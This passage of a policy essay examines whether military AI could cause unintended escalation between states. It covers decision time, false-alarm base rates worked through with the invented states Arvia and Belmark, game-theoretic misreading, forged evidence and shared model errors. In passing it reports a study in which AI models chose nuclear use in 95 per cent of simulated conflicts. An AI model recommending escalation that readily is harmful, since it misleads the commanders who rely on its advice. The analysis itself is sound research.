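GC REAIM describes two ways AI could reduce the risk of escalation. Faster processing might detect a possible attack earlier, giving leaders more time to judge whether it is real. Governments could also use AI to notify each other promptly of military activities, translate messages and make sure that both sides have the same information. A government can pursue the first on its own, but the second requires its rival's cooperation.

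Pakistan raised the best objection in its reply, warning that AI for intelligence and surveillance could give false confidence to a state considering a pre-emptive strike on its opponent's nuclear forces. Better awareness may reassure a government that no missiles are coming, but it may also convince that government that it knows where all the enemy's missiles are. The effect depends on what the software finds and what the government wants to do with that information. Even inaccurate software can create this danger, because the government only has to believe it has found the missiles.

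GC REAIM considers it unlikely that current AI will make the battlefield radically transparent. But it reports a fear that much more capable systems could lead to breakthroughs in ocean surveillance that expose the submarines nuclear powers rely on to retaliate after an attack. If current systems can't reveal that much, states should be less tempted to strike first, but their leaders can also expect less help from AI in determining whether an attack is under way.

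### What the warnings rest on

The summary and conclusions of the United Nations report cite no experiment or historical case, and their only numbered footnote points to an earlier UN report on autonomous weapons. UNODA cites no studies either. That is normal for a record of what people said, but neither document can show whether the speakers were right. Mexico wrote that "the evidence suggests" that technical failures capable of escalating a conflict persist, but it didn't name the evidence. Indonesia acknowledged that the effects of military AI on peace and security remain underexplored and called for more comprehensive studies.

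GC REAIM set a higher standard. The commission wrote that nobody should label something a risk or an opportunity because of what a system could "potentially do", and that discussion must rest on evidence. Its report has 170 footnotes in the first 33 pages. But the commission did not always follow its own rule, and a few pages later it wrote that AI could "potentially" reinforce nuclear stability. The footnote to its main sentence on how shorter decision times might lead to miscalculation or inadvertent escalation refers readers to technical weaknesses described earlier in the report. Those weaknesses are a reason for concern, but the footnote cites no study showing that people made worse decisions in a crisis because they had less time.

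One citation is misleading. The commissioners state that it "has been established" that autonomous weapons have a "war bias", but their source is a paper by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues on language models in military and diplomatic decisions. Choosing an aggressive policy in a simulation is different from selecting and attacking targets, so the paper can't establish how autonomous weapons behave.

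The commissioners had better support for their concern about excessive trust. They cite a study by Horowitz, himself a commissioner, and Lauren Kahn of how people and AI make decisions in national security settings, which is at least direct research on human behaviour. But trusting software too much leads to war between states only if nobody corrects the resulting error, one government acts on it and the other responds with force, and a study of trust cannot test those later steps.

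The documents also differ in how clearly they separate escalation between states from harm to civilians. The distinction matters because an army may bomb the wrong house without changing its government's relations with other states, and a false warning of attack may harm nobody until a government responds to it. GC REAIM's report covers the two subjects in separate parts, but it discusses trust and bias mostly in the part on armed conflict and never fully explains how the same weaknesses might affect a government that is still at peace.

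The United Nations report separates the risks of escalation from the legal and humanitarian risks, but it groups the benefits together. The benefits listed under international peace and security include calming crises, protecting civilians and keeping soldiers safe when they clear unexploded bombs. In his own conclusions, the Secretary-General names human responsibility and accountability as the main challenge. He also expresses concern about AI in fighting in densely populated areas and urges nuclear powers to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. He doesn't repeat the governments' warning about miscalculation and unintended escalation, which appears elsewhere in the report.

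### Speed as a sales pitch

Some critics think the summits have accepted the technology industry's claims about speed. *Artificial Urgency* (2026), an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, makes this criticism of the A Coruña summit. Speakers on the opening panel contrasted the rapid development of AI with the slow pace at which armed forces buy equipment, and recommended shortening the buying process. Participants repeatedly spoke of "AI solutions" without saying what problem the software would solve. According to the article, company marketing and public boasting by governments have created an artificial fear of falling behind.

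The article replies that people decide which technology to build, pay for it and choose when it is ready. Military procurement is slow partly so that engineers can check whether a system is safe and fit for its purpose, and a government that shortens the process too much loses the chance to find faults.

This criticism is about how fast armed forces acquire AI, while the warning about decision time is about how fast officers act once they have it. An army could spend ten years testing a system that gives its commander thirty seconds to decide, or rush into service a tool that only schedules truck repairs. Even if the article is right about the hype over development, people in a crisis might still have too little time to decide.

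The criticism fairly describes some of the talk around REAIM. Brekelmans, for example, called for developing AI quickly because of Russia and China. In his foreword to the GC REAIM report, the Commission's chair, Byung-se Yun, writes of AI's "breakneck pace" and compares the technology to an unbound Prometheus. Such language makes haste seem natural even when the writer is asking for rules.

The Just Security article is less fair to the written results. It itself praises the A Coruña text for practical recommendations on testing and procurement, and credits the opening panel with explaining what AI can and cannot do. Participants in the MAPS Dialogues had already warned that beliefs about gaining an advantage could push systems into use too early. The article also plays down how much has changed by tracing the methods behind AI to the 1940s. The age of a method is a poor guide to what current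 systems can do, and armed forces already use some of them in war, including Maven.

The article's main example of harm is the Israeli army's use of decision-support systems in Gaza. It says these systems speed up identifying and tracking targets, and links them to the heavy loss of civilian life. The charge is serious, but it concerns how a war is fought and doesn't show that AI makes one state misread another.

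The companies that sell these systems and the diplomats who warn about them assume that the software helps a headquarters decide faster. The UN report and the MAPS summary contain this assumption but no measurement of how long officers took to decide before and after they received the software. If staff used the saved time for checking, the companies' promise and the diplomats' warning would both be exaggerated.

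## Why less time to decide could turn a false alarm into an attack

Governments in the UN and REAIM talks warn that AI leaves less time to decide, but a short deadline causes an unwanted attack only through a chain of events. First, a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. A further check would expose the mistake, but it would take longer than the leader thinks they can wait. With only the first report, the leader decides that waiting is more dangerous than acting and orders an attack. The other government sees an unprovoked attack and responds with force.

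Losing minutes to decide makes a difference only if the alarm is false, a further check is available, and the leader would attack without it. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

### What a single alarm tells a leader

Suppose Arvia, the invented state whose software mistook a repair convoy for an assault force, uses the software to classify 100,000 suspicious movements by its neighbour Belmark. One in a thousand is the start of a real attack. The software detects 99 per cent of the real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the harmless cases.

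A single alarm means only a 9 per cent chance of attack, though most officers would trust an alarm from a system this accurate. Of the 100,000 movements, 100 are attacks, and the software catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless movements, which adds 999 false alarms. Arvia therefore gets 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a severe crisis raised the share of real attacks from one in a thousand to one in twenty, an alarm from the same software would have an 84 per cent chance of being real.

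Now suppose Arvia has time to send a patrol after each alarm. The patrol is as accurate as the software, and its mistakes are independent of the software's.

| Evidence | Real attacks | Harmless movements | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises the alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Patrol also reports an attack | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Patrol reports no attack | 1 | 989 | 0.1% |

The second check greatly reduces false alarms because two unrelated observers would both have to misread the same harmless movement, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. But having time to gather evidence doesn't help if officers ignore what they find, as Arvia's duty officer ignored the report of trucks full of gravel.

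### When waiting looks too dangerous

A leader has to weigh the chance of an attack against what he would lose by being wrong. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the loss he avoids by acting against a real attack, and C the cost of acting on a false one. If he waits, his expected loss is p × B. If he acts, it is (1 − p) × C. Acting is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

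p > C / (B + C)

Suppose Arvia's leader believes that a surprise attack would destroy his air force on the ground and lose him the war, so he puts B at twenty times C. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. After a single alarm, the probability of a real attack is 9 per cent, so a leader who follows the rule and has no time for the patrol attacks, even though such alarms are false ten times in eleven. He would do so even if he understood the odds perfectly and trusted the software no more than it deserves.

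If he can wait for the patrol, he attacks when the probability of a real attack is 91 per cent and holds back when it is 0.1 per cent. Over all 1,098 alarms, acting at once means 999 attacks on a country that was doing nothing. Waiting reduces these to 10, but he also ignores one real attack. Even if missing that attack causes twenty times the loss of a mistaken attack, C, the total loss falls from 999C to about 30C.

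Waiting may mean that the response saves fewer aircraft. With these numbers, the leader should still wait unless the delay would destroy about half of B. A delay loses more of B against a faster opponent, and at some point the leader does better to skip the check.

The result also depends on the action being considered. One alarm is enough only when B is more than about ten times C. A mistaken nuclear launch could do as much harm as the attack it was meant to prevent. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real falls far short. A general may see much less harm in moving guns to a ridge, and so may do it on weak evidence. Short deadlines are therefore more likely to produce hasty smaller steps than a sudden nuclear strike, although a government that fears losing its weapons to a first strike will put B much higher.

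### A second report from the same evidence

The patrol helped because its errors were unrelated to the software's. Suppose Arvia's leader instead uses the extra half hour to have the software analyse the same drone video again. The second analysis will repeat the first result whether the convoy is an assault force or a repair crew, so the probability of an assault stays at 9 per cent. If he mistakes the repeat for independent confirmation, he will think it is 91 per cent. A cautious leader who would never attack at 9 per cent might well attack at 91 per cent, so the extra time would have made an attack more likely.

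Overlap between two observers' errors is harder to notice when it is only partial. Suppose half of the false alarms come from something that fools both observers, such as engineering vehicles that look like armour from any angle. A second report then raises the probability of an attack to only 16 per cent. In a modern headquarters, an image label, a mark on the combined intelligence picture and a paragraph in a written summary can look like three independent reports when all come from one video.

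In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer suggest that requiring several layers of human authorisation before any use of nuclear weapons could reduce the danger from technical failures and biased judgement. A second official may reason better than the first or ask for a fresh source. But if both read the same display and ask for nothing more, the second authorisation takes time without adding evidence.

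### Whether AI shortens or lengthens deliberation

The Global Commission suggested that faster analysis could instead give leaders more time. Horowitz (2026), one of the commissioners, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that recognising a missile launch sooner "could buy back time" to consider a response. Horowitz thinks this could ease the pressure to strike hastily after a false warning.

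Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. Analysts need 8 minutes to recognise the launch and staff need 7 to transmit an order, which leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide. A check by a separate radar takes 12 minutes, so he has to decide without it. If software recognises the launch in 3 minutes, the leader gains all 5 minutes saved, because the software doesn't change the missile's flight time. He then has 15 minutes and can wait for the radar.

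In a conventional crisis, the deadline depends on how quickly the rival's headquarters can act, and the rival can buy software too. If Belmark's forces need 25 minutes to attack and AI cuts that to 20, Arvia's leader is back to 10 minutes. If AI cuts it to 15, he has 5, which is less than he had before either country bought the software. The claim that AI gives leaders more time is therefore most convincing for missile warning, where the physics of flight sets the deadline. But engineers have little real data for that task. As Horowitz points out, they would have to train the software on simulated attacks, which makes errors more likely.

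Staff may also use the time saved to make more decisions. If Arvia's analysts examine 10,000 movements a month instead of 1,000, at the same 1 per cent error rate they will get about 100 false alarms instead of 10. Each alarm may then get no more attention than before. In *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar for NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, Horowitz mentions more false alarms as one possible drawback of automated early warning.

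*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes deadlines that are inherent in a situation from deadlines that an organisation creates. A missile in flight, which typically arrives in under 30 minutes, sets a deadline of the first kind. The paper's example of the second kind comes from press reports in which anonymous Israeli sources described pressure to approve targets in Gaza as fast as software proposed them. These accounts show how superiors, by rewarding output, could use up the time that software saves, but they are about targeting and can't show what happens in a warning centre.

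Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that AI saves time in missile warning, calling the hope an illusion. Good test results don't rule out a rare false alarm, so people must check every detection. The software may make mistakes that no human observer would make, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Checking could take at least as much time as the software saved.

Amoroso and colleagues are right that a government must subtract the time spent checking the software's output from the time the software saves. If the software saves 5 minutes but its output needs 3 minutes of extra checking, the leader gains 2 minutes, and if the extra checking takes 8 minutes, the leader loses 3. But older sensors also produced false alarms that people had to check, so only the additional checking counts against AI. Amoroso and colleagues don't give a measurement of that additional time, and they call their conclusion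 "legitimate doubts".

Better accuracy could help even if it saved no time. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if governments implement it properly. In Arvia's case, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would cut false alarms from 999 to about 100, and a single alarm would then mean a 50 per cent chance of attack. A leader with a 4.8 per cent threshold would still attack on every alarm, but he would launch about 900 fewer mistaken attacks.

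### What speed does to military plans

Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" was about autonomous weapons. In a talk summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on how they speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices. The argument about control applies to decision-support software only if human approval becomes a formality. The argument about speed applies more readily, because the software can help a headquarters plan and order attacks faster even when people still approve them.

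At the seminar NTI reported on, Horowitz said that a country fighting at machine speed may win sooner but may also lose sooner. His 2026 article applies this to nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose a conventional war before it has time to think may adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. It may also authorise commanders in advance to fire without a further order. Under either policy, the government gives up in advance a later check that could show a warning to be false.

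The rule C / (B + C) assumes that the leader uses his evidence well. Horowitz adds that haste itself makes people rely more on quick, intuitive judgement and less on slower reasoning (the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2). If so, a leader with ten minutes may use the same facts less well than one with an hour.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that governments would commit to such fast procedures. Their nuclear plans already account for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want reliable systems. He expects governments that are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike to take fewer risks with AI. The threshold rule supports this expectation, because a government that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate gains less by acting early, which makes B smaller and raises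 the threshold. His argument from military caution is weaker, because he concedes that Russia's reported interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is a large exception.

The same false alarm would be more dangerous in some countries than in others. SIPRI points out that Russia and the United States keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to launch, which gives other sources time to report however fast the software runs. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, whereas China may require a collective decision. But India and Pakistan are so close together that a missile's short flight leaves little time to check an alarm, even if one side's warheads were in storage when the crisis began.

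### The stock market as a warning

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical crisis in which two states have placed swarms of autonomous weapons close together. The software in each swarm must respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, perhaps by firing before the enemy can destroy the swarm, so no human has time to intervene. The software could misidentify sunlight glinting off metal as a rocket flame and start the fighting.

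States would have a reason to build such swarms. Altmann and Sauer quote Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, as saying that the side with better algorithms and faster reactions may win. They also quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber warfare. He conceded that a less restrained competitor might force it to reconsider. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) argues that shrinking reaction times threaten to make the human supervisor a liability.

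Neither side could rehearse the encounter beforehand, since it depends on how the two sets of software react to each other. Altmann and Sauer give two commercial examples of such interactions going wrong. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. One seller eventually intervened before anyone had bought the book. More serious was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices in New York collapsed. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell at great speed, played an essential part. Automatic circuit breakers suspended the fast trading and kept the damage from spreading.

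Both cases show that programs can follow their owners' instructions and still produce a result no owner wanted. Requiring each state to test its own software would not catch this, because the fault appears only when the two systems interact. No authority can make two hostile states pause the way an exchange can pause all its traders. A hotline may help, but only if both governments choose to use it and believe what they hear.

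In other respects, the market is a poor model of a military crisis. A market order takes effect almost at once, but ships and brigades take hours or days to move, which gives people time to talk. Cyber operations come closer to the speed of trading. Another difference, which Altmann and Sauer note, is that small market crashes and interventions happen daily, so exchanges can adjust their circuit breakers, whereas armed forces rarely have a crisis to learn from.

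Altmann and Sauer's argument is about software that can fire, and they expect runaway escalation only when both sides have autonomous weapons. They also support a ban on such weapons. The comparison with the market fits decision-support systems closely only when officers on both sides approve recommendations almost automatically.

*Crisis Instability and Preemption* (Gavin 2017) compares cyber weapons to the railways of 1914. In one well-known account, rigid mobilisation timetables based on rail transport pushed Europe into the First World War. Gavin notes that scholars have challenged this account, though he still finds the comparison useful. People can keep repeating a striking story about technology forcing leaders to act even after the evidence for it has weakened. The same may happen with the flash crash if writers use it to prove that military AI is likely to cause a "flash war".

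### How far theory can go

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), a policy note for the Global Commission's expert series, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical "2030 Flash War" in the Taiwan Strait. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's AI classifies the collision as deliberate and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences, and Taiwan's systems respond by deploying coastal missile batteries. Officers cannot keep up with the recommendations, and within 48 hours the conflict escalates to a limited nuclear exchange.

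Johnson defends such fiction as a way to find routes to conflict that ordinary analysis might miss. The scenario raises useful questions, such as whether software can deploy missile batteries without a person's approval. But Johnson decided that diplomacy would fail and that each system would misread the other, so the ending is not evidence of how likely those failures are. The timing is also odd, because two days is short for diplomacy but long enough to examine video of the collision, question the crew and telephone the other capital. Lack of time could explain the war only if something kept the leaders from using those two days.

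Under the threshold rule, a careful leader with accurate software can still attack by mistake, so better statistics training alone would not remove the danger. But this result depends on the numbers in the example. If Arvia's leader put B at five times C, his threshold would be 17 per cent, and he would wait after a single alarm. Formal reasoning cannot supply the real values of B and C, which are mainly the judgements of particular leaders and may change during a crisis.

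Horowitz accepts that the evidence needed to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability does not yet exist, and that logical arguments support both sides. He suggests that each side may be right at a different time. When a technology is new, people trust it too much and miss its errors. After accidents they trust it too little, and may lose the extra warning time that an improved system could give them. With experience, their trust comes to match the system's performance. Even then, he adds, slight distrust of a good missile-warning system could be a useful safeguard.

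This is a plausible account of why the same software might shorten deliberation in one decade and lengthen it in another. But Horowitz calls the model notional, and it gives no dates or error rates that an army could use to tell which stage it had reached. A SIPRI publication describes the effect of military AI on nuclear escalation as "relatively underexplored". The theory does imply that researchers would need to measure how long an independent check takes, how often it corrects the software, and whether people given more time use that time to check.

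## How AI could make states misread each other

A leader who receives a warning of attack tries to find out whether an attack has already begun. In many crises, though, the other government has not yet decided what to do. Its decision depends partly on what it expects its opponent to do, so each side has to guess what the other expects.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The book includes Schelling's earlier paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which asks whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still be driven to attack. Schelling described a "multiplier" effect, in which each person's fear of what the other fears makes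 an attack more likely.

### A game between two frightened states

Arvia and Belmark, the two invented neighbours, must each choose at the same moment whether to wait or strike. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | Belmark waits | Belmark strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia waits | 4 each | Arvia 0, Belmark 3 |
| Arvia strikes | Arvia 3, Belmark 0 | 1 each |

Both governments like peace best, and neither gains by attacking a rival that it knows will wait. But if Arvia expects an attack, it does better to strike as well, because 1 is better than 0. Let q be the probability, in Arvia's judgement, that Belmark will wait. Waiting is then worth 4q to Arvia, and striking is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Waiting is better when:

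4q > 1 + 2q, which means q > 1/2

If both sides buy targeting software that finds more of the enemy's aircraft before they take off, a lone striker gets 3.5 instead of 3. Striking is then worth 1 + 2.5q, so waiting is better only if q is above two-thirds. Peace is still the best outcome for both, and neither government has become more aggressive.

Schelling's multiplier can make this small change decisive. Suppose Arvia and Belmark each see a 40 per cent chance that the other is already set on war, and each assumes that the other would otherwise prefer to wait. A peaceful Arvia that is 60 per cent confident Belmark will wait also waits under the old payoffs, but strikes under the new ones. Arvia knows that a peaceful Belmark will reason the same way and strike too. The chance that Belmark attacks therefore rises from 40 per cent to certainty, although Belmark is no more likely to want a war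 than before.

Protection lowers the required confidence. If hardened shelters raise the victim's payoff from 0 to 0.5, the required confidence falls from 67 per cent back to 50 per cent, even with the new software.

Arvia and Belmark move once and cannot talk, whereas real governments can take small steps, watch the response and send messages. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that simple games like this are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The game is still useful for separating two effects of AI that people often confuse: a change in what a first strike would gain and a change in what each side expects the other to do.

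The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why those expectations are often too gloomy. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe, and tend to see a rival's conduct as more planned and centrally directed than it is. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises his "spiral model", in which two states that want only security still end up competing, because the steps that protect one make the other less secure. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis concluded that cooperation is more likely when states lose little by being exploited, gain little by exploiting others and expect each other to cooperate, and military AI could affect all three conditions.

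### Software that a rival cannot count

Governments can count ships, tanks and warheads. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that they can estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but not what its models can do in battle. Experts disagree about whether tests accurately measure the abilities of even civilian models. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, even though aircraft and missiles are much easier to count than software's abilities are to measure.

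A false belief about the software is enough to do harm. If Arvia's analysts conclude that Belmark's new system has raised the value of surprise to 3.5, they will conclude that Belmark now needs 67 per cent confidence to wait. Arvia then has less reason to expect restraint, even if the system doesn't work and Belmark's own generals ignore it. A World Economic Forum article (2018) warned that a nuclear power afraid of losing its weapons to such a system would look for any way to restore the balance.

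Belmark would find it hard to reassure Arvia by describing what its software can do. Governments have reason to hide powerful software and to exaggerate what weak software can do, so Arvia can learn little from Belmark's claims or its silence. Showing that the software works badly would be more convincing, but it would also reveal where to attack.

AI Frontiers says there is a general belief that AI rewards whoever strikes first, and compares it to the mistaken belief before 1914 that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when they favoured the defender. Nobody knows yet which side military AI will favour, but the argument depends only on leaders expecting it to favour the attacker.

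### An order or a malfunction

In a hypothetical case, a Belmark drone fires on an Arvian patrol. Arvia's government wants to know whether a person ordered the attack, because an order would make further attacks more likely. Belmark blames a software fault, but it would give the same explanation if it had ordered the attack, so Arvia learns almost nothing from it.

A reassuring signal is informative only if a hostile government is less likely to send it than a peaceful one. Suppose Arvia thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Belmark's attack was deliberate, and Belmark then grounds every drone along the border. If 80 per cent of governments would do this after a fault, but only 10 per cent would do it while planning more attacks, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 5 per cent.

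Decision-support software makes the explanation harder to prove, because a person did approve the shot. Belmark would have to show that its officer had relied on a wrong classification. The most convincing evidence would be the system's records, which would also show Arvia how the software finds its targets.

Jervis's work suggests that Arvia will tend to suspect a plan. But uncertainty about who gave an order existed before AI, and it can help a government hold back. In 1962, Soviet commanders in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and Washington did not retaliate. The possibility of a malfunction could likewise let a leader avoid retaliating without looking weak. The warning about attribution therefore holds only if governments assume the worst when in doubt. Experiments on how people interpret a rival's AI can test that assumption.

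Johnson applies the stability-instability paradox to the same problem. This is the idea that nuclear weapons deter large wars while allowing small conflicts to continue. If cheap drones make small clashes more common, governments will have more ambiguous acts to interpret, and even a low rate of misreading could matter.

A government may also want its rival to doubt that people are in control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable, because the leader could no longer abandon it at the last moment. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, they also warn that a state could falsely claim to have such a system, since uncertainty alone might make an opponent back down. After such a bluff, rivals would have less reason to believe the state when it blamed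 an accident on a machine or promised that people were in charge.

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the work of a Harvard study group, argues that autonomous weapons make conventional threats more credible, because a state might really carry out an attack that is cheap and precise and needs no large mobilisation. But calling up reserves and moving brigades costs money and disrupts the economy, so a bluffing government is less likely to do it. A state that threatens without mobilising therefore gives its opponent less evidence of how serious it is.

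### Missing the signs of restraint

Governments often show restraint by not acting, for example by keeping a fleet in port or not bombing the enemy's capital. Software trained to detect threats may have no category for such choices. Johnson argues that AI systems often lack the context to interpret human behaviour, especially when an action is ambiguous or depends on culture and politics.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In peacetime, submarines rarely leave port ahead of schedule, and it is alarming when they do. In a crisis, a government may send them to sea early because they are safer there, which reduces the pressure on it to strike first. A model trained only on peacetime data might classify this move as preparation for war.

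Johnson illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario called "Operation Island Freedom". During a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the AI on an American ship misclassifies a drone swarm's reconnaissance mission as an attack and destroys several Chinese assets. China's systems classify the strike as deliberate escalation and recommend retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before people fully understand the situation. The scenario begins with a deliberate invasion, and its worst step occurs because people lose control of a machine that can act, so it is more relevant to autonomous weapons in an existing war than to software that advises a government at peace.

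Barry Posen's book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) describes a misreading that requires no technical failure. In a conventional war, one side bombs radars and command posts or hunts submarines because these help the enemy fight. But the enemy may also need them to detect a nuclear attack or retaliate after one. The enemy could see the campaign as the start of an attempt to disarm it, and consider using its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

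Targeting software could make Posen's problem worse even when it works as intended. It may correctly rank a radar as important to the enemy's air defences but omit that the same radar watches for nuclear missiles, so someone on the staff has to notice. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or over 350 a day. Iran had no nuclear arsenal, but planners striking a nuclear-armed state at that rate could easily miss a site with a double role. They could reduce the danger by marking such sites in the software before a war, but they can mark only the ones they know about.

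### Forged evidence and shared mistakes

Both sides in a crisis also have reasons to deceive each other. AI Frontiers describes recent Chinese wargames about how to "break intelligence", in which opposing AI systems try to distort each other's picture of reality. A government might feed false data to its rival's software to hide an attack. It might also exaggerate its defences to deter an attack, but end up frightening its rival into striking early.

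Others can also use AI to forge evidence. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, says AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated after India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields spread at the same time. The centre argues that such disinformation could easily have led to a longer conflict. The forgeries did not stop India and Pakistan from agreeing to a ceasefire the same day. But they may still do lasting harm, because analysts who know such forgeries exist have more reason to doubt genuine video of an opponent's troops in their barracks.

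In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could trigger one by amplifying cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. A leader with hundreds of reports to read could easily overlook the one showing that the other side is holding back. This risk depends on AI producing more material than it helps staff to sort, since good summaries would leave a leader with less to read. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Lin earlier outlined three hypothetical crises in which AI could contribute to nuclear escalation, involving Taiwan, North Korea and a NATO exercise.

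A government can normally protect itself against one agency's mistake by asking others. If three agencies each misjudge a rival's intentions one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will be wrong in about 3 per cent of cases. If all three rely on the same model and share its mistakes, all three will be wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the cabinet will hear no dissent. Giving each agency its own sources doesn't help if the fault is in how the model interprets them.

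Some conditions for this already exist. The Belfer Center notes that a few large companies dominate the AI industry and that smaller states can license their models for military use, so allies, as well as agencies, could share a blind spot. Still, agencies may adapt a model to their own data and ask it different questions, which would make their errors overlap less. In either case, it is valuable to check a model's output against other sources. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* reports that in spring 2026, US officials seeking further confirmation found that a language model had wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear material.

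### How AI could make rivals easier to read

AI could give leaders earlier warning and make each side more confident that the other will wait. NTI (2025) lists greater confidence in warnings and new forms of cooperative security among the opportunities, but it also lists new pathways to nuclear escalation.

If Arvia can see that Belmark's brigades are in their barracks, it has a good reason to wait. Monitoring also makes a surprise attack less rewarding. If Belmark knows that Arvia would notice preparations for an attack, it might expect only 2.5 from striking alone, which would lower the confidence it needs to wait from 50 to 40 per cent. Monitoring makes both governments safer without requiring either to trust the other's word.

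Surveillance can also encourage a first strike, as Pakistan told the Secretary-General. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that tracking another country's nuclear forces could be destabilising. Suppose monitoring raises Arvia's confidence that Belmark is peaceful from 60 to 70 per cent, but also raises the payoff for striking alone from 3 to 3.7. Arvia now needs to be 77 per cent confident to hold back, so it strikes even though it is better informed and more confident than before. The case for monitoring therefore depends on software being better at revealing preparations for an attack than at locating the weapons needed for retaliation.

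Rivals could try to secure that balance together. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that states can work with potential enemies to guard against surprise attack while keeping their own military policies. They might share images of barracks and airfields but keep submarine patrols secret. Each side would have to believe that the shared images were genuine.

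Another proposal is to use AI to explore how an enemy might respond before acting. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, rejects giving machines authority over nuclear weapons but wants planners to use models of Chinese decision-making. He gives an imaginary forecast of China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons:

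| China's response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| None | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters worries that a conventional attack might provoke a nuclear reply, a danger Posen described. He concludes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Commanders would treat its predictions as one input among several.

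Peters's figures imply a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear reply, but nobody could check such a forecast against experience. Even if the figure were correct, there would be a more than one-in-four chance that ten similar attacks would all pass without a nuclear reply. *Learning to Love the Bomb?* (Keay and Peters, 2025) acknowledges that any conclusions about limited nuclear war are provisional because nobody has ever fought one. Peters also cites a study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts. A model that uses nuclear weapons too readily in simulations might also overestimate how likely Chinese leaders are to use them.

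The exercise could be useful even if the percentages were worthless, because the model would only need to suggest plausible responses. These may include one that the staff had overlooked, such as China doing nothing and waiting for an American explanation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining, which might prompt planners to think about how a war could stop. But a commander who has seen a figure of 68 per cent on a screen may find it hard to treat it as only a prompt for discussion.

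Another possible advantage of software is that it doesn't get tired or angry. An analyst at the end of a night shift may overlook a report of trucks full of gravel, and one who has lost friends in the fighting may assume the worst. Johnson is mainly concerned with the dangers but accepts that AI can reduce human error. The benefit is most convincing for long, repetitive work such as comparing images. It is weaker for judging intentions, because a model may have learned from documents that angry or frightened people wrote. Software also doesn't make the leader who reads the assessment any less tired or angry.

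### If political aims decide

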